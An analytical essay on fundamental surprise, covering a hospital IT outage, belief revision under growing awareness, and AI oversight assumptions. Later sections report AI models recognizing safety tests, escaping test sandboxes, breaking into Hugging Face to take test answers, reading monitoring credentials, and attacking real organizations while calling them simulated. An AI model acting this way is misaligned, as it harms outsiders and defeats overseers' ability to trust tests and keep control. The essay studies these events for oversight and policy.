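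Identifying patients was harder. Every order and test result has to be matched to a patient's record number, and the hospital could no longer issue these numbers. The emergency department had been about to introduce "quick registration", which takes only basic details at first, so staff started using it early. But different departments used the same data field for different information, and several patients got "lost" in the system. Staff then switched to a set of record numbers and preprinted armbands that the hospital kept for mass-casualty incidents. Planners had intended these for a flood of patients, but they also worked with a normal or low number of patients and very little capacity to register them. Staff matched the emergency numbers to the regular records afterward.

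Wears and Webb considered the use of finance staff the most novel adaptation. These employees had nothing to do because they could not produce bills, so the hospital used them as runners to carry orders, materials and results around the building.

Only the runners were close to purely improvised. The command system, the quick registration and the armbands all existed in some form before the outage, and the hospital found new uses for them. The line between exploitation and exploration is blurry because an organization can use a reserve it built for one emergency to develop a new way of working in another.

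The improvisation also started late. Wears and Webb mention a "brief initial delay", but Wears's account in the RISKS Digest describes a longer one. The fault had split the network, and frontline workers struggled to convince the help desk that the system was down. The hospital did not convene its command group until 3:30 on Tuesday afternoon, roughly 16 hours into the 67-hour outage.

Once the hospital recognized the outage, at least everyone knew the computers were not working. Wears and Leveson argued that total failure is relatively easy to guard against, compared with software that keeps running and does something unsafe. They described another hospital where staff had reloaded part of a pharmacy database from a backup. The reload was incomplete, but the system seemed to work. It then listed drugs that the patients' doctors had never ordered, and a nurse found the problem by comparing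 the new list with the previous day's. Staff rebuilt the deliveries from old printouts and handwritten orders, which they could do only because the hospital had not automated everything. AI evaluators whose test gives plausible but wrong scores are more like this second hospital, and they may have no separate records to fall back on.

### A broken part, or a department that did not know its own systems

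At first the hospital treated the outage as a situational surprise. A part had failed, as parts sometimes do, and people had always been somewhat aware of the danger because the hospital had suffered another total IT failure 13 years earlier. On this view, the hospital needed a better supply of spare parts and better plans for working without computers.

The discovery about the permissions led to a different interpretation of the failure. The IT department had wrongly assumed that it understood its systems and could maintain them, and that only sabotage could compromise "root" access, the highest level of control over a computer. Vendors and consultants had been installing things for years, and nobody knew what else they had left behind.

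Wears and Webb insisted that neither reading is the correct one and that a full understanding requires both. The readings also apply to different people. If someone had told the hospital on Monday morning that the network hardware would fail that night, the clinical departments could have postponed Tuesday's operations and brought out the armbands, so their surprise was mostly about timing. The IT department could have had a spare part ready, but the servers still would not have started. IT's surprise was fundamental by Lanir's first mark because it refuted a basic belief.

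One can reasonably object to calling the failure a fundamental surprise. Availability Digest, a trade newsletter, discussed what is evidently the same outage in 2011 and noted that periodic restart tests would have revealed the problem in a controlled environment. Wears had made a similar point. He thought the reluctance to restart was understandable, because a working system is precious even when it has known flaws, but a restart might have exposed the changes when people could more easily have recognized and corrected them. If the staff avoided restarting because they suspected that the servers might not come back, they were never fully confident that they understood their systems. Neither of Wears's accounts documents what the staff believed beforehand, so the case for a fundamental surprise depends on what they said afterward.

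Even so, an earlier restart would probably have astonished the staff, but on a night they had chosen, and perhaps while the people who had worked on the abandoned project were still around to ask. The objection therefore counts more against the idea that nobody can monitor for a fundamental surprise. The staff could have scheduled a restart simply to test something they relied on, without imagining that an abandoned project had changed their file permissions. An AI company can likewise test its procedure for shutting down a model without first guessing why the procedure might fail.

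### Why the larger lesson stayed in the IT department

After the outage, every major unit in the hospital reviewed its own performance, and the command group combined the results into 104 lessons. These were local and technical, but they were useful because another widespread IT failure was almost certain to happen sometime, whatever its cause.

The IT department learned something more general. It reviewed earlier changes to its systems, resolved to stop vendors from making unmonitored or undocumented changes, and required records of what each installer had done and who was responsible. Its leaders accepted that their knowledge was incomplete and that they should work in "continuing expectation of future surprise". Wears and Webb found that this lesson mostly stayed inside IT. They called the outcome a classic fundamental surprise error, though the label fits the hospital as a whole much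 better than the department.

Timing was part of the reason. The hospital attributed the failure to hardware almost from the beginning, and nobody understood the full story for about 36 hours. By then the first explanation was hard to dislodge. It was also true, though incomplete, and the hospital could fix some of the problems it revealed, such as the lack of spares. Meanwhile, patients needed care around the clock, so people concentrated on what they could do immediately. Because they managed rather well, finding the underlying cause seemed less important.

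The full story was also hard to explain. A senior manager without technical training could understand that a part broke, but could not easily see why unknown changes to file permissions were more alarming. Wears and Webb looked for a cover-up and found none. The IT leaders explained what they knew as they learned it. There was little blame, and no one was fired as a scapegoat. During the outage, an essay on how complex systems fail circulated among senior leaders, who largely agreed that it described their situation. Candor and a lack of blame may help an organization learn, but they were not enough here.

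Nor did anyone at the hospital have the job of pursuing the question. Wears and Webb wrote in 2011 that health IT had no safety oversight, and that no person or group at the hospital was responsible for the safety of its computers. They traced this to the history of such systems, which began as billing software and gradually took on clinical work. They called this process "criticality creep", in which a function that was optional when installed becomes one that patients' lives depend on, without anyone deciding that it should.

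*Why digital health fails silently* (2026) pointed to a 2025 revision of the SAFER Guides, which give hospitals guidance on contingency planning, monitoring and governance for electronic health records, but noted that safety practices still vary widely.

The last obstacle was a new computer system. Nine months before the outage, the larger hospital group had committed to buying a single records and ordering system from a different vendor, and major parts of it were due to go live nine months after the outage. Senior leaders had little time for anything else and saw little reason to study the hidden faults of a system they were about to replace. Wears and Webb thought it was misleading to see this as a clean replacement. The old system's faults might disappear with it, but the new one would also have vendors, consultants and abandoned projects.

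A related project suggests how a replacement plan can crowd out safety work. *Reducing Risks by Engineering Resilience into HIT for EDs* (Wears, Wreathall and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort from 2008 to 2012, based mainly at a teaching hospital in Jacksonville, Florida, to write safety guidance for hospital software. During the project, the hospital changed its IT strategy and lost local IT leaders, and people there saw concern about IT safety as opposition to the new plan. The report does not identify Jacksonville as the site of the outage, so this may be a second example or more detail about the first.

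The lesson that "we do not fully know what is in our systems" would have been most useful to the senior leaders, who chose the vendors, approved the schedule and decided how much to spend on testing. But they still attributed the failure to a broken part. Wears and Webb asked whether the lesson was of any use to clinicians, since clinicians must prepare for the loss of their computers but can do little to prevent it, and that doubt seems right for a nurse or a surgeon.

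In November 2002 a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston accidentally flooded the network with data, and the hospital worked on paper for most of a four-day outage. Kilbridge (2003), in *Computer Crash*, drew a lesson about the organization's responsibility rather than the researcher's, because the hospital had been running a large network on a design meant for a much simpler one. The chief information officer, John Halamka, talked to reporters early on, and said in *All Systems Down* that he could make up for his mistake by telling everybody what had happened. This shows that the organizational explanation for a failure can reach the public, but not that the hospital's senior leaders changed how they ran it.

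Wears and Webb later expanded their study into a chapter for the second volume of *Resilience engineering in practice*, edited by Nemeth and Hollnagel (2014). About three years after the outage, they had gone back to some of the main participants and found that the hospital had adapted well to the outage itself but had virtually forgotten the larger lesson. The few people who remembered it had in effect gone into self-imposed exile.

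## Surprise in terms of probability

The hospital's IT staff had presumably never considered that an abandoned project might have changed their file permissions, which is different from considering it and judging it very unlikely. Someone who gives a possibility one chance in a million can raise that probability when evidence arrives, but someone who has never thought of it has no probability to raise. Probability theory has a standard rule for revising probabilities but only disputed proposals for adding a new possibility.

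### Updating over a fixed list

Suppose an AI model deletes some files during an evaluation, and an investigator considers three possible causes. She assigns a probability of 0.6 to a badly worded instruction, 0.3 to a bug in the testing software, and 0.1 to a fault in the model's training. She then learns from the logs that the instruction was clear, so she drops that cause and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.4. The bug rises to 0.75 and the training fault to 0.25, so the bug is still three times as likely as the training fault.

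The investigator has used conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. When a person learns that A is true, their new probability for B should equal their old probability of A and B together, divided by their old probability of A. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule into two requirements, that the person becomes certain of A and that all probabilities conditional on A stay the same. The rule is conservative because it changes only what the evidence directly affects.

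Conditionalization needs a complete list of possible causes from the start. The three probabilities already add up to 1, so there is no room for a fourth cause. The rule also cannot raise the probability of a cause that the investigator has set at exactly zero, because multiplying or dividing zero gives zero. A situational surprise fits this scheme well, because it is an outcome that was on the list with a low probability, but a fundamental surprise often does not fit.

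### Adding a possibility

Now suppose that, before anyone reads the logs, a colleague suggests that an intruder got into the test environment and deleted the files. Nobody had considered this. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for when a person starts to consider a possibility they had not thought of before.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should give up probability in proportion, so that their relative odds stay the same. If the investigator gives the intruder 0.2, she multiplies the probabilities of the other three causes by 0.8, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The name fits because ordinary learning undoes the step. If the investigator later rules out the intruder, conditionalization restores the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

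Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about choices. The main one is that if two options differ only in what they pay under the old possibilities, discovering a new possibility should not change which option a person prefers. Someone who would rather bet on the bug than on the training fault should still prefer that bet after hearing about the intruder.

Their model covers three kinds of discovery. It starts from a list of actions and a list of consequences, and a "state" specifies which consequence each action would have. With two actions, such as releasing an AI model and holding it back, and two consequences, harm and no harm, there are four states.

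- A new consequence adds states. With three consequences there are nine.
- A new action, such as releasing the model to a few users, splits each old state in two, making eight. The two halves together keep the old state's probability.
- A new link makes a state possible that people could already describe but had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but saw no connection between them.

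The Israeli analysts who read Hamas's attack plan and dismissed it were in the doctors' position.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø conceded this and replied that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair answer to a theorist, but an investigator's most important question may be whether the new possibility deserves a probability of 0.2 or 0.002.

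Some evidence suggests that people follow the rule. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, gave the simplest argument for it. If an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles and somebody adds red ones, black and white remain equally likely, however many red marbles there are. They tested the idea on students, and Becker and colleagues (2023) later reported results for 344 participants. The students watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, then estimated the share of each. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn and tipped its 15 balls, which had a value the students had not seen, into the original one. The students lowered both estimates but on average kept the ratio between them nearly constant.

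Before the surprise, almost none of the students assigned any probability to a prize they hadn't seen. Even among the 193 who had been warned that balls with new values might be added, only 6 did. This is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, because the students were estimating what was in the urn at that moment.

Keeping the ratio was also the right answer in this experiment, because all the old balls were still in the urn. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, added a situation in which the old arrangement might no longer hold. When this "regime change" was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. So it matters a great deal whether a new possibility adds to the old ones or undermines them.

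### When the old odds should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can itself be a reason to favor one old possibility over another. They give three counterexamples:

- Nineteenth-century physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Nobody had thought of special relativity. Once physicists knew of the theory and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in the possible answers.
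- A man's partner says she has to work late, and he sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning his surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship.
- A filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, then realizes for the first time that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy. The filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

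The filmgoer's case matters because the old odds changed even though no new kind of film was added to the list. The filmgoer only divided the old possibilities more finely, which Steele and Stefánsson call refinement, as opposed to expansion.

Defenders can reply that the person in each story first becomes aware of something, which leaves the odds unchanged, and then learns something, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing new happens at the supposed second step to prompt the learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it, and Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of the revision before they can state a rule for the extension. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) develop a more general model in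 which a discovery can also rule out some old possibilities.

An overseer can leave this dispute unsettled, because on either account someone has to check whether the new possibility bears on the old comparisons before scaling the old figures down. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the odds should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on them. But they argue that awareness growth leaves no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't, so the check may have to cover many beliefs.

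### Passed tests that lose their meaning

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safe models pass a safety test 95% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 30% of the time. The model takes the test three times, with independent results, and passes each time.

A dangerous model would pass three times with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, and a safe model with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857. Multiplying each by its starting chance gives 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.0027 for "dangerous and passed" and 0.9 × 0.857 = 0.772 for "safe and passed". The chance that the model is dangerous after three passes is therefore 0.0027 divided by their sum, or about 0.35%.

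If the model then failed a fourth test, the chance would rise to about 4.7%. That would be a situational surprise, and the evaluators could handle it with the same formula and test.

Suppose instead that the evaluators discover that dangerous models can recognize the test and pass it as often as safe ones. The three passes are then no longer evidence either way, and the chance that the model is dangerous returns to 10%. The estimate has risen about 29-fold, far more than it would have after a failed test, even though the model has done nothing new.

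Reverse Bayesianism gives the wrong answer if the evaluators apply it to their latest figures. They have refined "dangerous" into "dangerous and able to recognize the test" and "dangerous and unable to", and the rule would have them divide the 0.35% between the two. They need to go back to the 10% and score the old results again. The answer depends on how many dangerous models can recognize the test:

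| Share of dangerous models that can recognize the test | Chance of danger after three passes | Lowest chance that any number of passes could reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | Close to zero |
| One in ten | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows why more testing is a poor response. If no model could recognize the test, ten passes would reduce the chance of danger to about one in a million. If half of the dangerous models can recognize it, no number of passes will reduce that chance below about 5.3%. If dangerous models always pass while safe ones sometimes fail by accident, passing is slight evidence of danger, and three passes raise the chance to 11.5%.

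A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the evaluators should apply the rule to their beliefs before the tests, so that the odds of danger stay at one to nine and only the meaning of the results changes. This works here only because the 10% estimate did not depend on the test. If the evaluators had based that figure on how many earlier models failed the same test, it would be in doubt too. To check for this and reinterpret the results, they need a separate record of the starting estimate, the reasons for it and each test result, not just the final 0.35%.

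### Estimating the chance of something new

The evaluators could also try to reserve some probability for possibilities they have not thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) modeled a person who expects to discover unknown consequences and has a belief about how likely that is. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all such as "something else" is well defined, because it means everything outside the known possibilities, and a person cannot survey everything. They accept that people may use a catch-all but see no proof that rationality requires one.

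Under some conditions, the probability of a surprise can be estimated. During the Second World War, the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a formula for the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, according to *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, from the series Snapshots of modern mathematics from Oberwolfach. The estimate is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a regulator has 200 incident reports and 12 types of incident appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is 12/200, or 6%. Ecologists use the method for unseen species, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) also mentions uses in language modeling.

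*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why counting single appearances works. If a report's type does not appear among the other 199 reports, that report would have surprised someone who had read all the others. Checking each of the 200 reports this way gives 12 surprises.

The 6% is the chance that the next report will be of a new type. It does not indicate what that type will be or how much harm it will do. It also depends on how finely the regulator sorts the reports. If the regulator files all 12 unusual cases under broad headings that already contain other reports, such as "cyberattack", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the danger is unchanged. Bar's test had the same difficulty with whether a threat was "on the list".

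A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes independent observations from a single, unchanging source. In the students' experiment, 20 draws would almost certainly have shown each of the two values several times, so the estimate for an unseen value would have been zero. That estimate would have been correct for the original urn but wrong once the experimenters emptied the hidden urn into it, because a fifth of the balls then had a new value.

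The conditions that produce AI incident reports change often, as developers release models with new abilities, users find new uses for them, and governments change what companies must report. Suppose half of next month's reports concern a new kind of AI agent, and 40% of those are of types nobody has seen before. If the old 6% still holds for the other half, the overall chance that a report is of a new type is 23%. Nobody could have predicted this from the 200 old reports, because they predate the agents. The reports may also not be independent, since one flaw can produce dozens of similar incidents within days.

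The estimate can still serve as a baseline. At 6%, the next 50 reports should contain about three new types. If they contain ten, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the source has changed.

### Dark speculation

Incident counts cannot cover a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) proposed imagining such events systematically and then pricing them, as insurers do. They took the idea partly from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed hypothetical attack.

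One paper sorts catastrophic events into observed, imagined and unimagined ones, and describes the unimagined as known to God alone. In its scheme, an agency writes a detailed scenario, which moves an event from unimagined to imagined. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with estimates for observed events, publishes the result and starts again with another scenario.

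The underlying loss model comes from insurance mathematics. For each type of risk k, the running total at time t is

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is small random variation, N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues set aside the gradual terms and focus on the sudden losses. If an average of λ catastrophes occur per year and the average loss from each is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

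Some invented figures show how the estimator works. If two observed disasters in ten years cost an average of $3 billion each, they contribute 0.2 × $3 billion, or $0.6 billion a year. If underwriters expect an imagined disaster once in 50 years at a cost of $100 billion, it adds $2 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues call the sum, $2.6 billion a year, the process-knowable risk estimate, and it includes nothing for events that no one has imagined.

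They compare this with an analyst who does not speculate but may still notice an imagined risk, with probability π. That analyst's estimate is off by (π − 1) × λ × ξ for the imagined risk. If π is 0.25, the estimate is $1.1 billion, which is $1.5 billion too low. The gap is widest in the early rounds, since this analyst may improve with time.

However, "too low" here means lower than the speculators' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the imagined disaster happens once in 5,000 years, it adds only $0.02 billion a year, and the true total for the two risks is $0.62 billion. The casual analyst's $1.1 billion is then much closer to the true total than $2.6 billion is. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume these average out to zero. They admit that an event that has not happened offers no "reality check", so underwriters who consistently guess too high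 or too low may never find out.

The main reason to keep scenario writers and underwriters independent is that people who have just invented a vivid, coherent disaster are badly placed to decide that it will almost certainly never happen. Separate underwriters can take the story seriously and still assign it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues worry that "hyperanxious" estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good cause. They find that separation helps if underwriters become more skeptical as the imagined calamity grows, but they assume this skepticism and do not test it. Underwriters could equally be least accurate on extreme events, where they have the least experience.

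Independence also protects only against mistakes the two groups do not share. Jericho Wall was certainly written independently of the Israeli analysts who dismissed it. Underwriters who share their institution's basic beliefs could likewise dismiss the scenario that matters most.

The model has other assumptions that look doubtful for AI:

- Nobody forgets. Carpenter and colleagues call this assumption critical, since an event that someone has imagined or observed must stay on the list. The hospital did not retain its larger lesson.
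- Disasters arrive independently of one another. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that damage in one sector can spread to others. They think the model can accommodate this.
- The danger does not react to the speculation. A misaligned AI system might favor harms that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, which conflicts with the step in their procedure that publishes them.
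- Sponsors can tell when to stop. The rule is to pay for another round as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost, but the benefit depends on an event that nobody has thought of yet.

Writing scenarios can still reveal precautions worth taking even if nobody can agree on the probability. Carpenter and colleagues regard this as one of the most important benefits, although their statistical comparison leaves it out. They also warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident about what they have not imagined.

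A deeper problem is that the model adds risks together. A new scenario adds a term to the sum and leaves the others unchanged. This works for an unfamiliar threat, but not for the discovery that dangerous AI models can pass a safety test, which changes the estimate for every danger the test was supposed to rule out. Allowing for disasters that tend to occur together would not solve this, because the fault is in the evidence behind the estimates. An agency using the method would also need to ask the underwriters, for each scenario, which of their existing estimates they would have to withdraw if it were true.

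## The assumptions behind AI oversight and the events that tested them

Overseers need to know what their estimates depend on to tell which ones a surprise has undermined. Laws and company safety policies rarely state their assumptions, so a reader has to infer them by asking what must be true for a rule to work. Some of these assumptions are probably inherited from the period before general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk management standards date from that period and address systems with a narrow task.

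Much of current oversight relies on five assumptions, and events in 2025 and 2026 tested all of them. The right-hand column shows what an overseer would have to redo if the assumption were false.

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Progress can be forecast | Schedules for building safeguards |
| Behavior in tests stands for behavior in use | Past test results, and every decision based on them |
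| Danger begins at release | The point at which legal duties start |
| Review keeps pace with development | The interval between reports, and how far to trust the latest one |
| Training effects stay near what was trained | The list of changes that call for a new test |

This list is unofficial, and others would draw it up differently, so it helps to tie each assumption to a written rule.

### Progress can be forecast

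Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Pistillo (2025) pointed out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that they must also describe how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months. Regulators can use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare.

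The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one measure of AI progress. They gave AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) real projects that freelancers had done for pay, and human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in that study succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

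The best score therefore doubled about four times in 13 months. A planner who had expected it to double once a year would have forecast about 5%, an eighth of the actual result. But the measure still works, because the judges still compare each result with a professional's work. A score of 41.3% means what it would have meant in 2025, so the planner can put the new figure into the old method.

This was a situational surprise for most overseers. It passes Matania's test because knowing when agents would reach 40% would have been enough for an agency to have its safeguards ready. The Code of Practice already allows for some error by letting developers give a range of dates.

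There are two reasons to hesitate. Anyone who read the 2.5% figure as proof that AI lacked something real work requires held a belief about how AI works, and the later result refuted it. Repeated errors of this size would also undermine the assumption that developers can use forecasts to schedule safeguards. If a safeguard takes a year to build and forecasts are regularly wrong by a factor of eight, the developer has to build it without knowing when it will be needed.

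### Behavior in tests stands for behavior in use

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Signatories to the Code of Practice proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable. Both rules treat a model's behavior in tests as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

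On December 2, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The finding is narrower than it may sound, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without acting differently. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspected a test just as often there, tests would still represent ordinary use fairly well.

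Anthropic has published a different figure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company arrived at it. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines the transcript of each behavioral test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal activity links awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

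The 43% figure is closer to what an overseer needs because it concerns choices. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. An evaluator could check by comparing cases with and without the suspicion, but at AISI's rate, only four cases in 100 lack it. Collecting 100 such cases would take about 2,500 tests, and those cases may be unusual in other ways.

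An accident in one of AISI's own tests shows how a model can make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, a practice it has since ended. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

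*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then reproduced the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

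Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July accident supports this recommendation, since the model mistook a situation involving real people for a simulation. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognized the test.

Good behavior is already hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and these have opposite implications for a regulator.

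Test awareness could count as a fundamental surprise because a correct forecast would not have repaired the tests, and a very large number of rules depend on them. It may not be one, because evaluators had been measuring it for some time and nobody has shown how much it changes behavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's surprise was situational, since it had expected these properties to weaken but underestimated how fast some of them would.

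Some institutions still take a passed test at face value. Lanir's term "relevance gap" describes their present state better than "surprise" does, because the mismatch between their assumptions and reality is growing and has been partly measured, but no event has yet forced anyone to withdraw a body of results. If somebody shows that a model passed because it recognized the tests, these institutions will have a fundamental surprise, and reassessing the old evidence could sharply raise their estimates of danger.

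### Danger begins at release

Product safety law mostly applies once a product goes on sale, and AI law has borrowed this approach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three assumptions that came with it: that companies finish developing a system before they deploy it, that risks come from use outside the company, and that legal duties begin when a product enters the market. The paper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress that defines deploying a model as giving access to it outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's safety policy partly relies on the same approach, since it requires safeguards only before release for models below its highest tier of ability.

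In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability, and had isolated the test environment from the open internet. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken the answers to the test.

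The intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the prototype was the main driver.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from the test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read the credentials for that monitoring tool.

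OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, three organizations in all. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, so they reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment.

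Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misconfiguration supports that view, as does the behavior of the newest of the three models involved, which stopped once it recognized that its target was real. But the oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

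Blaming a misconfigured machine could easily become a fundamental surprise error, but Anthropic also drew a wider lesson. It concluded that a test environment can be dangerous even if it contains nothing sensitive, because a capable agent is itself a threat. It therefore found that such environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models.

In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Counting AISI's accident, at least four organizations had run tests that reached outsiders.

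### The EU's research exemption

These events raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Two provisions limit its reach:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models if scientific research and development is the only purpose for which a company built them and put them into service.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

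The meaning of "into service" is therefore crucial. The Act's definition includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, argued in 2025 that the provisions fit together as follows:

| Stage | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Research and testing before the company puts the model to use | No, under Article 2(8) |
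| Use inside the company, including for developing products | Yes |
| Use inside the company only for scientific research | No, under Article 2(6) |
| Release to customers | Yes |

Several arguments favor wide coverage. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. Pistillo added that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The Code of Practice also calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life cycle, which Kwon and Casper saw as an attempt to close the loophole.

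However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI called the main model in the Hugging Face case an "internal-only research prototype", which is close to that wording. The phrase "in the Union" may also matter, since both companies are American. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if people's rights are not affected, and a company would struggle to call a break-in at another firm purely internal.

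The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A laboratory test does not fit that definition well, even if the agent escapes and reaches the internet.

Pistillo's argument is the most careful of these, but it wouldn't settle the summer's cases in the Commission's favor. Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use but not earlier testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. The Commission's strongest argument may be that not all the models were unreleased prototypes. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required developers to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require them to report future ones. An escape involving only a prototype would be harder to bring under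 the Act.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office then sent formal requests for information on topics including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

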